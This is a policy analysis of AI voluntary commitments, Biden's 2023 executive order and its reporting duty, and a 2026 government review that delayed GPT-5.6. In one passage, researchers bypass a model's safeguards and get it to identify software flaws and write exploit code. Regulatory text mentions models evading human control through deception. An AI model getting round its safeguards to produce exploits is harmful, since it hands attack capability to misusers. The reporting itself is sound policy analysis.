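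One explanation for weak results is that nobody punished companies that broke their promises. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could rely on a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice, the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

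Evidence from environmental regulation complicates the case for backing AI pledges with threats. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to regulate themselves were more likely to go on to comply better with the law if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

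Short and Toffel explain this by motivation. Regulators can strengthen or weaken a company's sense that it ought to behave well. A facility that signs up voluntarily may believe in its promises, while one that signs to escape a penalty may do only enough to remove the threat. Close surveillance makes neglect easier to discover but doesn't necessarily change why the facility signed.

Some of the difference may come from which facilities were threatened, since regulators presumably threaten those they trust least. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, which they see as a substantial limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling organisations. This suggests that AI pledges are least likely to change the developers whose behaviour is most worrying.

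Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence. Every facility they studied was already subject to the Clean Air Act, so even those that promised without an explicit threat could face sanctions for breaking the law. Their study is also compatible with King's view, because he compared whole programmes, while they compared facilities that had all promised to regulate themselves. A threat might persuade many more companies to sign while lowering the share of signers who follow through.

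For AI pledges, it therefore matters whether anyone regularly inspects what developers do, not only how stern a government sounds. A White House warning without inspections would combine an explicit threat with weak surveillance, and Short and Toffel associate both with less follow-through.

The threat of legislation also makes a pledge's effect harder to measure. If developers believe that Congress will legislate unless the industry improves, even those that did not sign have a reason to improve, because a new law would apply to them too. As they improved, the gap between them and the signers would shrink, and the pledge would look useless even though the threat behind it had worked.

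### Why AI doesn't allow a clean estimate

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored well above those that signed that September. This gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than an effect of signing early. The early group included nearly all the largest developers of frontier models, which had more safety staff and more reason to test their products whether or not they signed.

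Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that the early signers scored higher because they had more time to publish evidence, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They hypothesize that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the one early signer with a low score, supports this because it was a much smaller company. But some large companies also scored poorly. Nvidia and IBM, which signed in September, earned only about half the points. The high scores went to companies competing to build the most capable general-purpose models.

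The better methods from environmental research can't fix this. A difference-in-differences estimate requires scores from before the pledge, and Wang and colleagues scored companies only afterwards. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index also came out after both main rounds of signing. Comparing early with late signers doesn't work, because the two rounds were only two months apart. Apple signed a year after the first group, but a single company is a poor comparison group.

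There are also too few companies to detect an effect of 5%, the size typical of the energy programmes. Only seven signed early, so each one accounts for 14 percentage points of any yes-or-no result for the group.

Suitable non-signers are even scarcer because most leading developers have signed something. xAI is not listed among the signers of the White House commitments, but it signed the Seoul commitments less than a year after the first White House round. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither had a published safety framework in June 2026. This is the kind of comparison researchers want, and it gives no sign that signing mattered for Z.ai. But it is only one pair, and the two companies may differ in other ways that affect whether they publish safety policies.

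Even with more companies, it would be hard to separate the effects of one pledge from those of another. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the same few developers faced the White House commitments, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit, while the EU was completing its AI Act. Their models were also becoming more capable, which gave developers additional dangerous abilities to test for. If a developer expanded its testing in 2024, any of these could have been the reason. The repeal of the executive order in January 2025 doesn't show what happens when the White House commitments are withdrawn, because it left them in place.

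The data on AI companies are also weaker. King and Lenox used emissions reports that the law required from both members and non-members, and they doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. Most evidence about AI companies comes from what they choose to publish. Vidovic and Khanna cite research which found that companies' voluntary reports to the US government about their greenhouse gas reductions were strategically biased. An AI pledge might lead companies to describe their safety work better without changing the work itself, but the better descriptions would still raise scores based on public documents.

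This lack of data is common in voluntary schemes. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, which found that 118 did not require companies to report monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring.

### Tracing decisions instead

*Attributing Benefits to Voluntary Programs*, a paper about programmes run by one EPA office, explores more practical ways to assess effects when data gaps rule out a rigorous statistical design. For AI pledges, the most useful alternative is probably process tracing, which political scientists and historians use to explain single events. An investigator looks for evidence of why one company made a particular decision, rather than estimating an average effect across companies.

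The investigator first puts the pledge, the decision and anything else that might have caused the decision in chronological order. They then consider what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If a company had approved and funded a testing programme before anyone proposed the pledge, the pledge did not cause the programme. Other evidence can strongly support an explanation, such as an internal memo proposing a new test "because we promised the White House". Not finding such a memo is only weak evidence against that explanation, since companies rarely publish them.

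Evidence of a company's plans is especially valuable if it dates from before the pledge. Job advertisements, budgets, draft policies and interviews can all show what the company already intended to do. Later explanations are less reliable, because the company may want to please a government by giving it credit, or to claim that it had always intended to act responsibly.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks months before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't explain why those frameworks first appeared, although they may have influenced later versions. Google's case is less clear because it published its framework in the same month as the summit, and a company that expects to make a promise may fulfill it in advance. To rule this out, an investigator would need to know when Google began writing its framework and when it learned what the Seoul commitments would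 require.

There is better evidence of an effect at Meta and Microsoft. Both companies published their frameworks in the week before the deadline, so the deadline very probably influenced when they published. It is harder to say whether they would otherwise have published later or never. A draft or a dated internal plan from before May 2024 would help to answer that. The timing also doesn't show whether either company changed how it tests models.

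Part of the counterfactual is also unusually clear for government testing. Developers could not have given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their models if the British government had not created the institute. Some government action was therefore necessary, but this doesn't show that the promises made at Bletchley in November 2023 were enough to secure that access.

Anthropic's record suggests that they were not. The company gave the institute no time to test Claude 3 before releasing it in March 2024, but gave it early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by June. Several things might explain the change, including Politico's embarrassing report in April, the Seoul summit in May, and the institute's growing experience with testing. Correspondence between Anthropic and the institute could show which mattered most. For example, if they had scheduled the June test before April, Politico's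 report could not have caused it.

The clearest case of cause and effect is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to fix two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers had at first dismissed the flaws, so they probably would not have fixed them so quickly on their own.

Even here, some uncertainty remains, because another outside tester might have found the same flaws before an attacker did. The case also shows only that access led to a specific repair, not that voluntary agreements make AI releases safer. Companies have more reason to publicise a quick fix than a warning they ignored, so the cases outsiders can trace may be more flattering than most.

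Investigators can fool themselves too, because it is easy to construct a convincing story once the outcome is known. To guard against this, they can write down, before looking at the evidence, what would count against the pledge having had an effect. It would also help if each company issued a short statement on the day of signing that listed what it already did and what it already planned to do. Outsiders could later exclude both from whatever the company claimed to have done because of the pledge, which would make the follow-up reports that Wang and colleagues recommend much more informative.

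## What the 2023 executive order did and what outlived its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. AI policies seldom end on a known date, so the repeal lets researchers compare how developers released their models before and after it. This comparison offers limited evidence of the order's effect, because the order directly required frontier developers only to report confidentially to the government, and outsiders can't see those reports. It never required publicly visible practices such as publishing system cards.

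### What Biden ordered and whom it bound

Most of Biden's order consists of instructions to federal agencies, which a president can give without a new law. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI might make that infrastructure more vulnerable. By late January 2024, the agencies said they had finished every 90-day task, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

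NIST's guidelines for industry, including those on red-teaming, were only advice. A few other provisions had more force than advice but less than law. Biden told agencies that fund life-science research to require the researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. This pressured suppliers without regulating them, because any supplier that refused to screen its orders would lose federally funded customers. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that train large models. Commerce proposed the rules within three months, but a proposed rule is not binding until the agency finalizes it.

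Only the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act fell directly on developers, and on anyone with a very large computing cluster.

News coverage often made this duty sound broader than it was. Biden required companies to report on a few of the subjects in their July 2023 White House commitments, mainly red-teaming and the security of model weights, but he didn't require them to keep the eight commitments themselves. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) nevertheless described the order as codifying them. Until NIST issued its red-teaming guidance, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run. It could also launch a model before officials had read those results. PPC Land (2026) overstated the duty when it wrote that developers had to conduct safety tests and share the results before public deployment.

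### How the reporting duty worked

The duty applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The definition published in the Federal Register gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

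A developer may not know whether a model fits this description until it has trained and tested it, but it does know roughly how much computing it plans to use. Biden therefore based his interim threshold for models on computing, setting it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He set another threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at that limit would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model that reached the first threshold, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical speed.

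The threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousand times lower. Biological models are generally much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed all of them. But the word "primarily" left a gap. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a paper by the research group Epoch AI, points out that a developer could train a general model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and include every known protein sequence in the data. The model would fall below the higher threshold, and the lower one wouldn't apply because most of the data would still be text.

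A company had to report its training plans, the security of its model weights, and its red-teaming results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. It also had to describe what it had done in response to those results.

Commerce began on 26 January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. This overstated the requirement, because most new language models were far below the threshold.

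A survey collects information once, while Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce in charge, proposed a regular system. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out how it would have worked:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned to start one within six months.
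2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. If they were unclear, it would have seven days to clarify.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

The bureau also proposed removing a condition from the order's interim definition, which counted a cluster only if all its machines were in one data centre. Under that definition, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

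The timetable didn't guarantee that the bureau would see any test results before a model's launch. Suppose a company plans a training run for May and notifies the bureau on 15 April. The bureau sends its questions the same day, and the company answers by 15 May, before it has a finished model to test. It completes its red-teaming in late June and launches the model on 10 July. The next notification is due on 15 July and the next set of answers on 14 August, so officials might first read the test results five weeks after the launch, although the bureau could have asked for them sooner.

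To address a related weakness, the Future of Life Institute recommended that companies report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. The law firm Hinckley Allen wrote in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies risked civil and criminal sanctions if they failed to comply with the proposed rule, which it expected to be final within months.

### What is known about the results

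At least some companies appear to have answered the survey. In its September proposal, the bureau wrote that it had used the survey to collect information and explained what companies that had "already submitted complete information" would need to do next. MeriTalk reported that the pilot survey had convinced the bureau that regular reports would be valuable. But the government has never published how many companies answered, which ones, or what they said. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

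It is also unclear what companies had to report to the government after the survey. The White House announced in January 2024 that they "now must share this information", but in September Commerce was still proposing a system for regular reports. A company that started planning a large training run in March 2024 could reasonably have been unsure whether it had to report it.

More is known about how many models crossed the threshold, because outsiders can estimate the computing used in training. Probably very few general-purpose models did. The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, a vague estimate given that it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It added that the minimum threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*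 (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released a month after the repeal, as the first in its data to pass 10<sup>26</sup>.

The table compares some well-known models with the threshold that applied to each. The figures for ESM3 come from its developer and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Compared with its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Half |
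| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 36% |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | June 2024 | Over 10<sup>24</sup> | Over 10 times the biological threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.6 times |

These estimates are rough. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores. In checks against known cases, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Gemini 1.0 Ultra just over the threshold. Epoch AI has no estimate for OpenAI's o1.

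xAI did the initial training of Grok-3 while the order was still in force. Shortly before the repeal, Elon Musk announced that this stage was complete and had used ten times as much computing as Grok-2, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so Musk's round number implies about three times the threshold. It is not publicly known whether xAI told the government about the training run.

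The clearest public example of a model that exceeded a threshold while the order was in force is ESM3, which designs proteins. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, puts its training computation at over 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In the announcement, the company promised to keep people in government informed but didn't mention a report to Commerce. Epoch AI had already found a Chinese protein model at about six times the biological threshold. However, the developers had finished training that model before Biden signed the order, and the bureau's proposal covered only people and companies with ties to the United States.

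There is no public evidence that the order led any developer to delay, change or cancel a launch or a training run. Because of secrecy, this isn't strong evidence that nothing happened, but there are other reasons to expect little effect. Developers didn't need permission to proceed, and reporting took little work. The bureau estimated that its proposal would take all the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them. That is trivial for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on training a single model, so they had little reason to shrink a model to avoid the paperwork.

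### What happened after the repeal

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land. In a second order three days later, he told officials to write an AI action plan and review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

| What | Part of Biden's order? | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
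| Developers' reports to Commerce | Yes, mandatory | The order's duty ended; no final rule followed |
| DNA screening as a condition of research funding | Yes | Trump renewed it in a later order |
| Government testing institute | Not by name | Continued under a new name, with more companies taking part |
| Company safety frameworks | No | Continued and spread |
| System cards | No | Continued, but several were late, thin or missing |

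The reporting system was not fully in place when the executive order was repealed, because Commerce had not finished the rule behind it. Public comments on the proposal, from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, had closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the repeal. Commerce doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the rule, and an online tracker still listed it as a proposal in early 2026.

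The threshold lasted slightly longer than the order. In the final days of Biden's presidency, Commerce issued an export rule that put new controls on the weights of certain advanced models. This rule also used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify the models it covered, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The rule survived the repeal because it rested on export-control law. But on 13 May 2025, two days before some of its requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

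Trump's Executive Order 14292 revived one of Biden's provisions, the funding condition on DNA screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan repeated the condition and, like the order, called for a way to enforce it.

The US AI Safety Institute also outlived the order. The Commerce Department had announced it within days of Biden signing the order and set it up inside NIST, where it took on much of the testing and guidance work Biden had ordered. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and wanted it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. It continued testing models and signed agreements with three more companies in May 2026.

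Standards slipped most visibly in system cards. OpenAI's deep research, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all came out in the six months after the repeal without a timely safety report. Fortune suggested one cause could be a growing belief among companies and some governments that safety procedures hinder innovation, and cited the repeal as a sign of Trump's lighter approach. It also quoted an academic, Wachter, who blamed increasing pressure to be first.

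The timing fits Fortune's explanation, but Biden never required companies to publish system cards. If the repeal made companies less careful about them, it must have done so indirectly, by suggesting that the government no longer cared. Competition had also led companies to hurry while the order was in force, as OpenAI reportedly did when it tested GPT-4o in one week.

### Had norms taken hold, or had the order never mattered?

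A company that continued its safety work after the repeal may have come to treat the work as normal, or it may have had its own reasons all along, in which case the order never mattered. The work would have continued either way, so we need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

The dates mostly suggest that the order didn't affect the practices outsiders can see. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 seven months before Biden signed the order, and Anthropic published its safety framework a month before. The order's high threshold and the lack of any known change to a launch also support this view.

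Some evidence suggests that norms also survived the repeal. Meta and Microsoft published their first safety frameworks within three weeks of it, when they could easily have dropped the idea, although the Seoul deadline explains the timing better than Biden's order does. Companies also continued to accept government testing, but Trump's administration still wanted them to, so their cooperation doesn't show what they would have done if nobody had asked.

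The late system cards are evidence against a strong norm of publishing them at launch, since an established practice should not have slipped so soon after a change of president. Some norm still seems to have remained, because most major launches came with a card and critics treated a missing one as a scandal.

Knowing whether any company kept sending Commerce the same information after 20 January 2025 would be much better evidence. A company that continued with no legal duty and no public credit would have shown that it accepted the practice, while one that stopped immediately would have shown that it had been reporting because it had to. No public record shows which companies, if any, did either.

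The order's best-supported lasting effect was on the government. Biden's instructions helped build its capacity to test models, and an administration that disliked his order still found that capacity useful. This doesn't fit neatly with either explanation, because an institution can survive even if the companies it deals with aren't particularly attached to its work. It's also hard to say how much credit the order deserves, since Britain was setting up its own institute at the same time and the United States might have followed without an order.

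### The case for and against the order

Supporters of the order can argue that voluntary commitments could not have produced this government capacity. Within three months, nine agencies had submitted assessments of the risks AI posed to critical infrastructure, and the government had begun a campaign to hire AI specialists, neither of which required a company's consent. The order's computing threshold also gave lawmakers who wanted to regulate only the largest models a standard way to describe them, which they had lacked, and some later laws adopted the same number.

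Thresholds also exempt small companies from rules. In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that thresholds help make policy proportionate, even though nothing special happens to a model when it crosses one. The institute also warns that a threshold based on computing power can become obsolete as hardware and training methods improve.

The main technical objection to Biden's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is that a dangerous model could eventually fall below any fixed threshold. More computing generally makes models more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The threshold was also badly timed, because it captured almost no general-purpose models while the order was in force but would soon have captured many. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and over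 200 by the start of 2030. Biden had anticipated the problem and told Commerce to update the threshold regularly, but Commerce kept the same number in its only proposal.

Critics also questioned whether Biden had the legal power to demand the reports. The Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre, argued that he had stretched the Defense Production Act, which is traditionally for producing, stockpiling and prioritising physical goods. Commerce answered in its proposal that the Act lets the president collect information to study the industries that supply national defence, and that the military increasingly depends on AI. Commerce's argument is reasonable because the Act's wording on collecting information is broad, but the department would have had more trouble using the same power to stop a model's release.

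The most damaging objection is that the order was easily undone. It lasted less than 15 months, and a new president revoked it with a signature. A final reporting rule might have been harder to remove, because agencies normally have to follow a formal process to repeal one. But that protection is limited. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule, it told officials not to enforce the rule and left the formal notice for later.

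Only Congress could have given the reporting duty a firmer legal basis, and it hadn't done so when Trump signed his order on frontier models in June 2026. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems.

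## How a voluntary review in 2026 came to delay releases

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its most powerful model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 customers instead of the general public, because the Trump administration had asked it to. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump had signed an order three weeks earlier to set up a voluntary review of such models, but the review didn't exist yet. Two weeks before the launch, the Commerce Department had used a binding legal power that led OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, to take two models offline. Fear of similar treatment probably did more to delay GPT-5.6 than the order did, although the public evidence can't prove it.

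### The order and the draft Trump rejected

In section 3 of the order, Trump asked agencies for the voluntary framework and for classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would make the decision. A developer could ask whether its model was covered before offering the government 30 days of early access, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

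In the text that the White House published, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The text sets no limit on how long those partners might have the model to themselves. If a developer finished a model on 26 June and gave the government the full 30 days, its partners would get the model on 26 July and the public would get it later.

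An earlier draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, would have allowed the government access for up to 90 days. The partners in this example would then have waited until 24 September. Trump called off the signing on 21 May and said he didn't want to do anything that might endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to a Politico report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026).

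Senior aides then revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day window, and that little else of substance changed.

Both versions included the same clause against reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because agencies keep any powers they have under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

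### What happened in June and July

| Date (2026) | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | Binds agencies only |
| 5 June | OpenAI says it will let federal agencies assess its models before release | Voluntary promise |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | None |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone | Binding |
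| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers | Government request |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Partial relief from a binding order |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | End of the binding order |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a general launch after talks and government tests | Disputed |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None |
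| 3 August | An official says the voluntary framework is final | Voluntary |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice.

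The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Neither the order nor its legal basis is public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law that lets Commerce privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain activities. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about computer chips bound for China but had never sent one this broad.

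Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found. The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if officials worried mainly about public access, since only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, and the limited preview began two days later. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general launch followed on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*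 (2026) reported.

### What OpenAI would have done otherwise

Altman's launch-day post on X is rare direct evidence of how the model would have been released without the review. He wrote that the preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

This is unusually good evidence because Altman described the plan before anyone knew how the review would turn out. His account also fits what he had told employees in a memo the day before. He had a reason to blame the government, since customers were waiting for the model, but he also needed the same officials' goodwill to launch it widely, so he had reason not to invent a complaint about them.

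If OpenAI had planned its open launch for 26 June, the request delayed public access by 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman predicted in his memo. The full delay may have been longer, because earlier talks with the government could have already pushed the launch back to 26 June. Either way, the request almost certainly changed how OpenAI released the model.

### What the order contributed

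It is much harder to show that the June order led to the request. On the day of the preview, OpenAI executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, another WIRED article. The administration announced the finished framework 25 days after GPT-5.6's general release. CAISI could test the model without the framework under a 2024 agreement with OpenAI. The White House also didn't need an executive order to make the request.

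The order may still have helped by making the administration's wishes clear. Three days after Trump signed it, OpenAI promised to let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 roughly as the order laid out, first to the government, then to trusted partners, and only later to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the preview as a short-term step while the company helped the administration develop the framework.

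However, the idea of starting with trusted partners predated the order. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, so officials had a recent example to follow. They could have made the same request to OpenAI and used the same testers without the order.

### Did OpenAI fear the same treatment as Anthropic?

By 26 June, OpenAI had good reason to take the threat of restrictions seriously. Commerce had just restricted a close competitor's models, and Quartz reported that both OpenAI and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as about as capable as Mythos 5. Lutnick, who had reportedly issued the order to Anthropic, took part in the talks about GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

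Refusing could have cost a company a lot of money. Anthropic had to stop offering Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after its launch. OpenAI's restrictions lasted 13 days, and it could still serve some customers during that time.

The two launches give some support to this explanation. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after Trump signed the order. Seventeen days later, under the same order, OpenAI withheld a comparable model from the public. Between the two launches, Commerce had shown that it could remove a model from the market within hours. But two launches by different companies are weak evidence, and the Amazon report may also have made officials more cautious. They might have asked OpenAI for a limited launch even if they had never used export controls against Anthropic.

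The best evidence against the threat explanation is that OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI also made its public promise on 5 June, a week before the controls. Axios' source said the government intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it was taking a stricter approach in general.

These facts better explain why OpenAI accepted government testing than why it accepted a restricted customer list. According to teiss, a cybersecurity news site, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A threat is therefore most useful for explaining why OpenAI accepted the customer list, which it didn't want.

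The date of the request would help settle this. If OpenAI agreed to limit its customers before 12 June, Commerce's action against Anthropic can't have been the cause. If it agreed later, the case for a credible threat would be much stronger. Press reports from 25 June show that officials had made the request by then, but not when they first made it.

It would also help to know whether Anthropic had refused a similar request. AllThings.How (2026), a technology help site, says the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic's release. If that's true, OpenAI had just seen the government penalise a company for refusing. But the site is a weak source for such an important claim. Anthropic's own accounts don't mention a request like this, and describe weeks of joint safety testing with the government before the launch.

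### Caution and commercial motives

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the limited preview. It wrote in its announcement that it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that the company had planned an open launch.

OpenAI's safety framework doesn't seem to have required the restriction either. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that it hadn't reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company's caution helps to explain its safeguards, which it tested with more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but not why only 20 or so customers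 could use the model.

The companies had commercial reasons both to release their models and to delay them. Waiting cost OpenAI sales and gave its competitors, including Chinese developers of open models, time to catch up. But O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that both companies were exploring stock market listings. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a sudden government ban on its best product.

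A company may also want to stay on good terms with the government because it is a large customer. When Trump signed the order, lawyers at Skadden noted that it contained no penalty for staying out of the review. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage for winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. These commercial concerns fit the threat explanation, because they are part of the reason a threat would work.

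### Cooperation or licensing by another name?

The administration describes the review as cooperation. On the day of the signing, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Fortune (2026). When Axios reported in July that the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

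The official's statement seems legally correct for GPT-5.6, since no known order prohibited OpenAI from releasing it. But OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did need approval, because Fable 5 was under export controls. The statement therefore holds for companies only until the government uses its other powers.

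OpenAI accepted the preview but argued against making it permanent. It said such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. Altman was more positive on the day of the general launch. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

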